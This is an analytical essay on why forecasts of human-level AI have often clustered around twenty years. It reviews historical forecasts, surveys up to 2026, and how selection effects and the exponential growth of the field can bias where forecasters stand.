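# Are AI researchers' timeline forecasts biased by working in a fast-growing field?

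## Why forecasts of twenty years need explaining

A timeline forecast predicts when a technology will arrive. Since the 1950s, researchers and writers have published such forecasts for human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people. In the 1960s, 1990s and 2000s, well-informed people predicted that it would arrive in about two decades, so the predicted date kept moving later. The evidence may have happened to point about twenty years ahead each time, or the number may depend more on the forecasters than on the technology. One reason to suspect the forecasters is that if a field grows fast until it reaches its goal, most people who ever work in it do so near the end, regardless of the evidence in any given year.

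### Twenty years, several times over

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original texts of many early forecasts, thinks people usually make too much of this line. Simon went on to say that humans would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as handling rough physical surroundings or serving customers face to face, so it is not clear that he meant human-level AI.

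The mathematician I. J. Good is a clearer example. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or roughly 13 to 30 years. In 1962 he predicted that machines would start to improve themselves explosively in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. Although the goal changes a little from one statement to the next, Good's predicted date moved sixteen years later in the eight years between 1962 and 1970.

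The best-known example from the 1990s is the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He knew that the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. People can keep repeating "within thirty years" without ever being proved wrong, so Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reduced ranges to their midpoints to compare forecasts, which would put Vinge's forecast at 2017, twenty-four years after he made it.

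Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as his average expectation in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). Those dates were sixteen to nineteen years away, which looks like the same pattern, but he had already been giving 2025 for ten years. The time remaining in his forecast had shrunk by a year every year, as it should when a forecaster learns nothing that would change the date. He has moved little since. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he still gave even odds for 2028 when it was only about two years away, though for a modest version of the goal. The pattern can therefore appear without individuals repeatedly postponing their dates, as long as new people keep predicting the same number of years.

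Twenty years was never the consensus. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within twenty years, and 42% thought it would take more than fifty. AI Impacts, a research group that collects and studies AI forecasts, puts the survey's median answer at fifty years and notes that this fits badly with the common picture of shockingly optimistic pioneers. But many forecasts do cluster around twenty years, and that cluster needs explaining. Of the 95 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala analysed, a little over a third lie 16 to 25 years ahead.

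### Horizons, medians and hazard rates

A forecast's horizon is the number of years between when someone makes it and the arrival date it gives. In 1960, Simon gave an arrival date of 1980, so his horizon was twenty years. The puzzle concerns horizons, which can be nearly the same across a set of forecasts even when the arrival dates are spread over half a century.

A median forecast is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance. Medians are the sensible default for comparing forecasts, because people mean different things when they "predict" a year. In an example from AI Impacts, one person names the year when human-level AI becomes more likely than not, while another names the year when it seems almost certain. In his post, Legg gave 2025 as his most likely year, 2028 as his average, and 2018 to 2036 as his 90% confidence range, so a journalist could have reported any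 of those four dates as his prediction.

Forecast dates also depend on how the goal is defined. Many surveys use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), while others use artificial general intelligence (AGI). Legg puts three to six years between what he calls "minimal AGI", which can handle the mental tasks most people typically perform, and "full AGI", which can also match exceptional human achievements.

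The hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the hazard rate for human-level AI were constant at 3.4%. The chance of getting through twenty years without it would be 0.966 to the twentieth power, which is almost exactly one half, so the median horizon would be twenty years. If human-level AI did not arrive in the first year, the same calculation would apply at the start of the next, and the median horizon would still be twenty years. A forecaster who believed this would move the predicted date a year later every January without committing a fallacy. A constant horizon therefore does not prove bias, but it does commit the forecaster to the odd view that another year of research brings the goal no closer.

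### Why insiders' forecasts carry weight, and what a constant horizon does to them

Researchers know which problems in their field are open, which methods have failed and what the next machines will be able to do. Little other evidence is available, because nobody can run an experiment to find out when a future machine will be built. Armstrong and Sotala therefore call reliance on experts "nearly unavoidable" in this area.

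They are pessimistic about it, though. In the research they review on expert judgment, experts do well at tasks that repeat and give quick feedback, and badly at unique tasks that give none. The first arrival of human-level AI is a unique event, and a researcher who forecasts it in mid-career may retire before learning whether the forecast was right. Researchers who are good at building AI systems may therefore not be good at predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

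A more specific worry is that the horizon stays constant while the field changes. Between 1960 and 2000, computers became enormously faster and several approaches to AI rose and failed. If researchers in 1960, 1980 and 2000 each said the goal was twenty years away, evidence alone could explain their agreement only if each year of progress had revealed about a year of further work. Good's case looks rather like this, since many researchers learned in the 1960s that the problem was harder than they had thought. But as a general explanation it requires a lot of coincidence. If researchers would say "twenty years" whatever the state of the field, their forecasts give no information about that state or about when the goal will be reached.

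Recent forecasts break the pattern, so whatever keeps horizons near twenty years does not do so under all conditions. In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. This cut the horizon from about 38 years to 24 within roughly a year. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median forecast on the website Metaculus fell from fifty years away in 2020 to seven years away, in 2033, by February 2026.

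### A class of ninety and nine classes of ten

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the cases one sees have been filtered in a way related to what one wants to know. For example, a school with one class of 90 pupils and nine classes of 10 has an average class size of 18. If every pupil is asked how large their class is, 90 answer "90" and 90 answer "10", so the average answer is 50. Every answer is true, but the average is higher because the large class contributes 90 answers and each small class only 10.

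Feld and Grofman (1977), in *Variation in Class Size, the Class Size Paradox, and Some Consequences*, worked out the general rule. If the sizes of the classes are s₁, s₂ and so on, the average pupil's class has

(s₁² + s₂² + …) / (s₁ + s₂ + …)

pupils, because each class of size s enters the average s times. In the example that is 9,000 / 180 = 50. The result exceeds the plain average whenever the classes differ in size at all, and in real institutions the gap can be large. At the State University of New York at Stony Brook in the spring of 1974 the average class had about 40 students, while the average student sat in a class of 147.

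Someone who knows how the filter works can undo it by giving each pupil's answer a weight of one divided by the size of the class. The ninety pupils in the large class then count together as one class, as does each group of ten, and the average returns to 18. Without the class sizes, nobody could tell from the answers that anything was wrong.

In AI forecasting, the years correspond to classes and the researchers to pupils. If a field grows until it succeeds, its last years are the large classes. Their size depends on the field's doubling time, the number of years it takes to double, which is ln 2 / g at a continuous growth rate g. Growth of 14% a year gives a doubling time of about five years. Turchin (2021), in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, assumes that the number of people who think about AI timing doubles every five to ten years, and infers that anyone now among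 them is probably about a decade from the end. Philosophers call this anthropic reasoning, which means reasoning from the fact that one exists as a particular observer at a particular place or time. The term is unrelated to the company Anthropic.

### The candidate explanations

Five explanations for the cluster of twenty-year horizons are in play:

- Forecasters read the evidence, and it did point about two decades ahead.
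- The forecasts reflect the forecaster's position in the field's growth, since most researchers in a growing field work near its end.
- Forecasters do not know how hard the problem is, and people who do not know tend to name a few decades.
- People who expect early success are more likely to join the field, and the field supplies most of the forecasts.
- Early dates are more likely than late ones to get said in public, written down and collected.

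Several of these explanations can hold at once. The funder Open Philanthropy (2016) suggests that people with no idea when a technology will come generally put it 10 to 50 years away, because ten years is about the soonest that sounds reasonable when nobody can see a path. If so, people who lean towards ten or twenty years might find AI an attractive career, while those who lean towards fifty choose other work, and journalists might then report the more exciting of the remaining forecasts. Together, these steps would produce a cluster of recorded forecasts around twenty years that no single step would have produced alone.

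The explanation matters because each one calls for a different correction. If researchers are reading the evidence well, a reader should take their dates roughly as given. If they expect an early date because they see their field growing, their forecast already reflects that growth, and a reader who cites it as a further reason for an early date counts it twice. If they don't know how hard the problem is, a reader should widen the range of dates, but it is not obvious that the middle of the range should move.

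Optimists about AI are more likely to join the field, so its researchers' forecasts should be adjusted to later dates. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* puts the size of this bias at "roughly decades", which is a very large correction to a forecast of twenty years. Readers cannot solve the problem by ignoring insiders, because, as AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out, experts are better placed than distant observers to make credible forecasts in their field.

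If the bias comes from which forecasts get recorded, the remedy is to survey everyone on a list instead of collecting the forecasts people volunteer. The 1972 survey offers some evidence for this, since its median forecast of fifty years was much longer than the famous predictions of the decade before. But surveying AI researchers doesn't correct for optimism among those who join the field, because people who thought it hopeless are not on the list. Moving a forecast later once for each bias would partly correct for the same people twice, since some of the late forecasts missing from the record belong to people who stayed out of the field because they expected AI to take that long.

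## What the records of AI forecasts show

A systematic collection of forecasts is a better test of whether they cluster around twenty years than famous quotations, which people often repeat because they turned out wrong. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter made such a collection for the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala analysed the collection in 2012 and counted 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI.

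### Ninety-five dates

The 95 forecasters had not all answered the same question. Some gave a single year and some a range, and some were predicting machines a little below or far above human level. Armstrong converted each entry to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, rounded down, and if a forecast gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. He treated a collection of expert opinions as one entry, dated by its median expert, so a survey of dozens of people had the same weight as one journalist's guess. He did not adjust the dates for partial AI or superintelligence, because the list had roughly as many forecasts of one as of the other.

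The midpoint rule could have produced some of the cluster. Armstrong had to judge whether a phrase like "within forty years" meant a deadline forty years away or a range whose middle was twenty years away. Whenever he read it as a range, it became a twenty-year forecast.

AI Impacts (2015) later reread the statements using a different rule. For each person, it recorded the earliest year by which the statement implied that human-level AI was more likely than not, and the latest year by which it implied that human-level AI was still less likely than not. The median was 2037 for the "more likely" years and 2033 for the "less likely" years, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's midpoint rule. These differences of three to seven years suggest that the midpoint rule did not create the cluster by itself, though it may have made the cluster tighter.

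Armstrong and Sotala then worked out each forecast's horizon. Of the 62 forecasts they classed as expert, 21 (34%) had a horizon of 16 to 25 years, as did 13 (39%) of the other 33. If horizons followed a constant hazard rate with a median of thirty years, the median in the AI Impacts version of the list, about one in seven would fall in that range. The real share is more than twice that, so the forecasts do cluster there, but the cluster contains only about a third of them. Forecasts often differed by fifty years, and seven were for dates after 2100.

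Fifteen of the forecasts had already failed by 2012. Most of them dated from before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, when interest in the field collapsed. Their horizons had much the same spread as those of the other forecasts, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a hint that newer forecasts suffered from the same errors. Fifteen cases are too few to support that conclusion. Also, a forecast can fail only once its date has passed, so one made in 2005 for 2030 could not have been among the fifteen, however bad it was. The similarity does suggest that people before the AI winter gave roughly the same numbers of years as people did around 2005.

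### A misread spreadsheet column

The more damaging result in the 2012 paper was that experts and non-experts, such as magazine writers, gave nearly the same forecasts. Knowledge of the field therefore seems to add nothing to the forecasts.

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that this result rested on a mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The public spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert, but it had one for how each person had arrived at the forecast, with entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". In that column, 62 rows were labelled "expert authority" and 33 were not, which matched the paper's counts of experts and non-experts. Sotala suggested that this column had become the "expert" column in the analysis.

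"Expert authority" seems to have covered experts who offered an intuition without giving reasons, and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. An expert who offered a model or an argument was therefore classed as a "non-expert". Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, who both work on AGI, were in that group, while the journalist Brad Darrach was in the "expert" one. Five people, including I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups because they had made several forecasts and gave reasons for only some of them. Grace called the division "pretty random", and two random parts of one list will look alike regardless of what experts know.

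Armstrong then counted again, grouping the forecasters by occupation and using horizons of 10 to 25 years, a wider range than in the paper. AGI researchers are those who aim to build general AI, unlike the larger number who work on particular AI problems.

| Group | Horizon of 10 to 25 years | Horizon over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
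| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He warned that the data were "incredibly sparse". The percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 forecasts, so the 54% for AGI researchers would be seven forecasts out of 13. If two of those seven people had said thirty years instead, the share would have been 38%.

After the correction, the data no longer support the conclusion that experts forecast just like everyone else. Forecasts differ a good deal by occupation, and the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers may be a sign that optimists choose to work on AGI. The corrected result removes one reason for thinking that experts have nothing to add, but it does not show that they forecast well.

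The cluster survived, with 36% of all forecasts still falling between 10 and 25 years ahead, but it is uneven across groups. About two thirds of the forecasts in that band come from AGI researchers and futurists, who make up about half the list. Among AI researchers outside AGI, 27% of forecasts fall in the band, and a constant hazard rate with a median of thirty years would put about a quarter there. The tendency to name these dates is therefore hard to see in this group, although Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still clearly showed it.

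### Whether horizons stayed the same over time

Checking whether people keep predicting AI in twenty years requires comparing older forecasts with newer ones, because most of the forecasts in a cluster around twenty years might come from one decade. AI Impacts made this comparison after cleaning the list, which included removing duplicates and some entries that had probably been included only because they were early.

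The correlation between a forecast's date and its horizon, the number of years until AI's predicted arrival, was 0.13, so newer forecasts had, if anything, slightly longer horizons than older ones. The correlation would be negative if forecasters in every decade had the same arrival date in mind, because each passing year would shorten the horizon by a year, and zero if they always predicted AI in twenty years. Taken at face value, the result favours a constant horizon over a constant arrival date.

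However, as AI Impacts points out, most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of one another. Even if the predicted arrival date never changed, horizons would shorten by only twenty years over that period, which is easy to miss when forecasters often disagree by fifty. Comparing forecasts from before 2000 with later ones has the same problem. For any given number of years, the share of people who expected human-level AI within that time differed by at most about 15 percentage points between the two periods, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

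The cleaned list has only six very early forecasts, though these should be the most informative. All six have horizons below the overall median of thirty years. If early forecasters had been no different from later ones, the chance of this would be 1 in 64. The pioneers who spoke in public were therefore probably more optimistic than their successors, which does not quite fit a constant horizon. The median arrival date among AI researchers was 1988 for forecasts made before 2000 and 2051 for those made afterwards. These medians come from only seven and sixteen people, but they are hard to reconcile with a predicted date that stayed fixed as time passed.

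### Surveys gave later dates

The MIRI collection contains only forecasts that people chose to make in public. Surveys have mostly given later dates than these. In Donald Michie's 1972 survey, the median forecast was fifty years. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by some time between 2040 and 2050.

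AI Impacts compared seven smaller surveys and sets of interviews with public statements by similar people. The median in a survey at the 2009 AGI conference was 2040, while AGI researchers who made public statements had a median of 2033. AI researchers interviewed by Alexander Kruel had a median of 2062, against 2051 for public statements. The largest gap was 23 years, in a survey by William Bainbridge. The AGI researchers Kruel interviewed had a median of 2031, slightly earlier than the public statements. The other three surveys fell within the range expected from the public statements. AI Impacts puts the typical difference at around a decade. This may be an underestimate, because someone who publicly says that AI will exist by 2060 may privately think it more likely than not by 2040, and the list of public statements would still show 2060.

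In 2016, AI Impacts and its collaborators began the longest series of comparable surveys, which polls researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences. According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the 259 people who answered the relevant question in 2016 gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at all tasks by 2061. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all of the questions between June and August 2022, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) did so again in October 2023.

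*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains how the 50% years in this series are calculated. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a continuous curve to each respondent's three points, combine all the curves into one, and publish the year at which the combined curve reaches 50%, so that year is not a typical respondent's answer. Fitting and combining the curves both involve judgement, so a difference of a year or two between surveys means little.

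| When | Who answered | Year of 50% chance | Horizon in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 British and American computer scientists | about 2022 | 50 |
| 2012–13 | four groups of experts | 2040–2050 | about 27 to 38 |
| 2016 | 259 published AI researchers | 2061 | 45 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 published AI researchers | 2060 | 38 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 published AI researchers | 2047 | 24 |

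These horizons were all much longer than twenty years until 2023, so people who judged expert opinion by public statements would have thought the field more optimistic than it was. The horizon also does not appear constant in the table. The forecast date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so the horizon shrank by about a year per year until the thirteen-year drop in 2023.

The thirteen-year drop probably resulted from what happened between the two surveys, above all the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A change of wording cannot explain it, because the questions were nearly identical. Wording can still make a large difference. In 2023, the median date for the full automation of labour was more than 69 years later than the median for HLMI, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes. The surveyed researchers therefore reached a horizon of about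 twenty years by bringing their date forward, whereas Good had reached his by postponing it.

### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

The researchers' median of 2047 for human-level AI dates from 2023, and it was still the latest one cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published in April 2026. A newer survey of more than 1,000 published researchers, from December 2024, gave a median forecast of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the same rank as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize (quoted in Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven. Researchers who were surprised by this may well have changed their minds about human-level AI too, so it would be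 a mistake to present 2047 as the field's current view.

More recent answers come from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. The institute also asks the questions of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events.

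In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI, which it defined quite strictly. A commercially available system would have to beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the panel would also have to agree that such a system existed.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047. These medians are 24 and 21 years from 2026, which is again close to the older figure.

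But those medians leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the chance given arrival before 2100 must be 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That happens in roughly 2057, halfway between the experts' 50% and 75% years. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but it puts the experts' unconditional horizon at about 31 years. The headline "experts say 2050" therefore makes the panel sound more confident than it was. The panel answered several months before the mathematical results of September and October 2026.

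The forecast dates are much earlier on Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone. The median there was 2055 in January 2022 and 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds*. It was still 2033 in February 2026, which 80,000 Hours says was two years later than the median a year before. The expected wait therefore grew by about a year over that period.

Metaculus and the panel measure slightly different things. The Metaculus definition includes robotic abilities, which makes it harder to meet, but a system could meet it without being able to do most remote office jobs. The participants also seem unusually interested in AI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters using the same definition gave only a 25% chance that it would be met by 2048.

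People who work closest to the technology give shorter horizons still. In early 2025 the leaders of AI companies were talking about two to five years, according to 80,000 Hours. Among independent forecasters, the AI Futures Project, a small group that regularly updates its timelines, has changed its forecasts the most. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the three forecasters' dates had become only slightly earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the three, then gave a 50% chance that before 2029 a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

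Three months later the whole group expected that milestone in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. That goal is at least close to human-level AI as surveys define it, and the deadline was little more than a year away. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI itself caused most of the increase. The forecast did not come from a habit of always naming the same number of years.

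People who know the technology well disagree about when AGI will arrive. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that it is several decades away. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* traces the disagreement between Erdil and Eli Lifland to how well benchmark scores measure progress towards human-level AI, not to how fast they expect the scores to rise. Two people can therefore correctly predict the same scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

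Some median forecasts in 2026 are still about twenty years out, but they come from broad panels whose members mostly used to give longer timelines. In the MIRI collection, people trying to build AGI predicted it in 10 to 25 years more often than other groups did. The company leaders trying to build it now have largely stopped giving that range and predict it in only a few years.

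## How growth places most researchers near the end

In a field that grows until it succeeds, how near the end most researchers work depends on how fast the field grows.

### Most scientists are alive now

Derek de Solla Price, a historian who studied science statistically, noticed a similar effect of growth in science as a whole. On the first page of *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he wrote that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive then.

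The figure follows from the growth rate. Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, found that the numbers of papers and scientists had doubled every 10 to 15 years for nearly three centuries, since Newton's day. Suppose the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and each lives for 45 years after starting work. Then half of all scientists in history started within the last 15 years, a quarter in the 15 years before that, and an eighth in the 15 years before that, so 87.5% of them are still alive.

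Price also wrote, in the longer quotation on the page *Derek John de Solla Price*, that a young scientist starting out at the time would live through 80 to 90 percent of all the scientific work done by the end of their career.

The calculation gives the same result in any year, as long as growth continues. Wang and Barabási (2021), in *Big Science*, still gave 80 to 90 percent, 58 years after Price. A scientist can therefore learn from the figure how fast science is growing, but not how much longer that growth will continue.

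### The time left to a random researcher

Suppose a field has N₀·e^(gt) researchers at time t, and grows at the continuous rate g until human-level AI arrives at time T. Let R = T − t be the number of years left. It is easiest to count in researcher-years, where one researcher-year is one person working for one year. The number of researcher-years worked with R years left is proportional to e^(g(T−R)), and therefore to e^(−gR). Dividing by the total, so that the shares add up to one, gives the density

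f(R) = g·e^(−gR).

The share of researcher-years with more than R years left before arrival is e^(−gR), or 2^(−R/D), where D = ln 2 / g is the doubling time. Half of all researcher-years fall within one doubling time of arrival, and another quarter fall in the doubling time before that. The mean distance from arrival is 1/g, or 1.44 doubling times, which is longer than the median because a few early researchers were very far from the end. The last log₂ 20, or 4.32, doubling times contain 95% of researcher-years.

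| Doubling time | Continuous growth rate | Median years left | Mean years left | 95% have less than | Share within 20 years of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 13.9% | 5 | 7.2 | 21.6 years | 94% |
| 10 years | 6.9% | 10 | 14.4 | 43.2 years | 75% |
| 20 years | 3.5% | 20 | 28.9 | 86.4 years | 50% |

For the median researcher to be twenty years from the end, the field would have to grow by only about 3.5% a year.

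The formula treats the field as if it had always existed. This hardly matters when growth is fast, because the early years contain so few people, but it matters a little when growth is slow. In a field that lasts 70 years and doubles every 20, the median is about 17.6 years before the end instead of 20. Counting each person once, by the year they join, gives the same distribution if the number joining grows at the same rate as the field.

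The position argument is that any particular researcher in an exponentially growing field is probably near its end, because most of the field's researchers are.

### Turchin's dates

Alexey Turchin applied the idea to AI in a 2015 online essay, *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival*. He started from a method that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott devised. In 1969 Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old, and assumed that he was seeing it at a random moment in its lifespan. On that assumption, there was a 75% chance that at least a quarter of its lifespan had passed. If so, it would stand for at most 32 years and be gone by 1993; it fell in 1989.

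If something is observed at a random moment in its lifetime, when it is A years old, the chance that it lasts more than R further years is A/(A + R). The median time left therefore equals its present age. Turchin dated the start of AI research to 1950, which made it 65 years old, so this reasoning gave a 50% chance of AI by 2080. He put the 95% point 1,300 years away, but the formula gives 1,235 years, because the 1,300 includes the 65 that had already passed. Either number is too vague to be useful.

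Turchin then measured the field's history by research output instead of time. He estimated that AI research doubled every five to ten years and used the faster figure. At that rate, the field would produce more research in the next five years than in its whole history. If he was at a random point in the total research output, there was a 50% chance of AI by 2020. He put the 95% point 15 to 20 years away, before 2035. Reaching it would actually take 4.32 doublings of five years each, or 21.6 years, which gives 2036, slightly later than his estimate.

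The choice of doubling time matters far more. According to the figures Turchin quoted, the number of AI publications at least doubled every five years from 1965 to 1995, but grew by only about 50% every five years from 1995 to 2010. The slower rate is a doubling every 8.5 years, and using it would have moved the 50% date to about 2024 and the 95% date to about 2052. Turchin justified the shorter doubling time by pointing to the neural network boom then under way.

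Human-level AI had not arrived by 2020, but this is weak evidence against a forecast that gave it a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date. With a five-year doubling time, the chance that it would still not have arrived eleven years after the essay would be 2^(−2.2), or about 22%.

Turchin made a different calculation in *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI* (2018). He counted 67 years since AI research began in 1951, which gave a 50% date of 2085. He then noted that the number of researchers had recently grown tenfold and divided the 67 years by ten, which left about seven years and a date of 2025. He called this "just speculation".

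Dividing by ten would be correct if the field had done one unit of work a year for 67 years and then jumped to ten, because the next 67 units would take 6.7 years. But the growth he described took about a decade. If the field did one unit a year until 2008 and then grew steadily to ten by 2018, it had done about 96 units by then. Doing as much again would take nearly ten years at the 2018 rate, giving a date of 2028, or about five years if growth continued, giving 2023. If the field had always grown tenfold per decade, the median would be one doubling time, three years, and the date would be 2021.

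Turchin repeated the 2025 calculation in his 2021 paper but still counted from 2018. He also wrote that growth of "an order of magnitude every decade" means doubling about every 2.2 years, close to the rate of Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip. Tenfold growth in a decade means doubling every 3.0 years, while doubling every 2.2 years would produce more than twentyfold growth. Elsewhere in the paper, he used a doubling time of five to ten years for the number of people who think about AI timing. Counting from 2021, doubling times of 2.2, 3, 5 and 10 years give 50% dates of 2023, 2024, 2026 and 2031, so his conclusion of "around 2030" depends on the slowest of these rates.

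### Growth can end without AI

A commenter on the 2015 essay pointed out that Turchin's calculation gave a 95% chance only that AI research would stop growing exponentially by 2035. Growth could stop because the field had succeeded, but also because AI had turned out to be impossible, people had found something more exciting to work on, or the money had run out. This objection seems right, and it applies to every version of the position argument, since the mathematics does not depend on why growth ends.

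Price expected science to stop growing for such reasons. Today in Science History quotes his estimate that another hundredfold increase would mean two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog, and spending twice as much money as existed. By 1965 Price thought scientific growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had been falling behind the old trend since about 1950. He calculated that the change from free growth to saturation takes about three doubling times.

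If a field levels off well before it succeeds, its typical researcher is much further from the end. Suppose a field doubles every ten years, then stays the same size for forty years until AI arrives. The growing period contributes as many researcher-years as 14.4 years at full size, and the flat period contributes forty years' worth. The median researcher is then 27 years from AI's arrival, instead of the ten years it would be if growth had continued.

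### How fast AI research has grown

Estimates of the field's growth depend on what one counts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers English-language AI publications, from journal articles to preprints. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, give attendance figures for NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, since its first meeting in 1987. Two other sources use arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal publication. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, counted the people who posted at least one computer science paper there each year, while Contaldi (2026) fitted growth rates to the monthly number of papers.

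| Measure | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications (Stanford HAI) | 2013–2024 | 102,000 to 258,000 | 8.2 years |
| NeurIPS attendance (Sokolov and Kogan) | 1987–2026 | about 600 to 35,000 | 6.6 years |
| Computer science authors on arXiv (Li and colleagues) | 2021–2025 | 156,000 to 309,000 | about 4 years |
| Computer science papers on arXiv (Contaldi) | 2022–2025 | 24% a year | 3.2 years |
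| Papers in arXiv's AI category (Contaldi) | 2022–2025 | 47% a year | 1.8 years |

The doubling times range from about two to eight years, far below the twenty years that would put the median researcher twenty years from the end. The growth also looks exponential, at least recently. *Position* (2025), a paper about the strain on AI conferences, fitted a constant growth rate to a decade of AI publications, and the fit explained 98% of the variation.

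The number of authors is the most relevant measure because it counts people. About two thirds of authors in 2025 had posted their first computer science paper on arXiv after 2021, a pattern similar to the one Price observed. But this figure probably overstates how fast the research community grew. Li and colleagues found that about three quarters of newcomers to arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, so many of them were already researchers. The broader count of publications suggests slower growth. It rose by only 6.3% in 2024, a rate that would double it about every eleven years.

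Paper counts used to be a fair substitute for counts of people. Li and colleagues attribute nearly all the growth in computer science papers since 2010 to growth in the number of authors. That relationship may be changing. Contaldi found a jump in submissions to arXiv around the start of 2026, just after the release of AI systems that can carry out long research tasks on their own. Paper counts outside computer science have since been 17% above trend, and in mathematics the number of single-author papers rose by 70% within a year. The AI category shows no such jump, so the growth rates in the table should still hold, but future paper counts will be a worse guide to the number of researchers.

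The group of people whose forecasts become known may also grow more slowly than the field. By Price's rule of thumb, half of all papers come from a core of authors about as large as the square root of the total number, so the core takes twice as long to double as the field does. If journalists and editors mostly ask these prominent researchers for forecasts, the typical forecaster would be ten years from the end in a field that doubles every five years, and twenty years from the end in a field that doubles every ten. Price's rule is only rough, and nobody seems to have measured how fast the group of public forecasters grows.

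### Scoring by year and by forecaster

Growth also affects how accurate a set of forecasts looks in hindsight. Suppose human-level AI arrives in year 100 of a field that doubles every ten years, and everyone in the field has always said "within twenty years". That forecast was right only in the last twenty years, which is 20% of the field's history. But the field doubled twice in that time, so those years include about 75% of all the forecasters.

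The size of the errors also depends on the method of counting. If everyone had instead said "in exactly twenty years", the average error would have been 34 years when weighting each year equally, but only about 13 when weighting each forecaster equally.

These researchers would have made the same forecasts whatever they had found in the laboratory, and 75% of the forecasts would still have been right. A historian who counted each forecast separately might conclude that the researchers had judged their field rather well, but only a success rate above 75% would be evidence that they knew something. Counting each year once removes the effect, as weighting the pupils' answers did for the class sizes.

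In year 99, before AI arrives, every forecast whose twenty years have run out is wrong. Those forecasts were all made in the first 79 years, when the field was small. Most forecasts are still open and will turn out right. The failed forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s are therefore weak evidence about what share of all the people who ever say "within twenty years" will be right.

### The shooting room

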